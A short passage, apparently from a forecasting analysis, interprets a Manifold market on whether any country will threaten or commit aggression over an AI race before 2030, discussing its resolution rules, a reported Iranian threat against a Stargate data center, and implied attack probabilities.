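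The closest match is Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, which stood at 59% on September 13, 2025, apparently with about ten traders. Traders bet on whether any country will "threaten or commit an act of aggression due to an AI capabilities race" before 2030, and the market resolves the same way as a Metaculus question. The attacker must explicitly cite the target's real or supposed AI advances, which include acquiring large amounts of computing power. Covert sabotage would therefore not count unless the saboteur announced its reasons.

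An explicit threat from a senior official qualifies, though, even if no attack follows. OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Iran threatened Stargate in propaganda videos in April. That threat probably would not qualify, because it depended on an American attack and the rules exclude purely defensive warnings.

The 59% is therefore an estimate for threats and attacks combined, by any country against any other. The implied chance of an attack would be about 12% if one in five of the qualifying outcomes involved an attack, and about 3% if one in 20 did.
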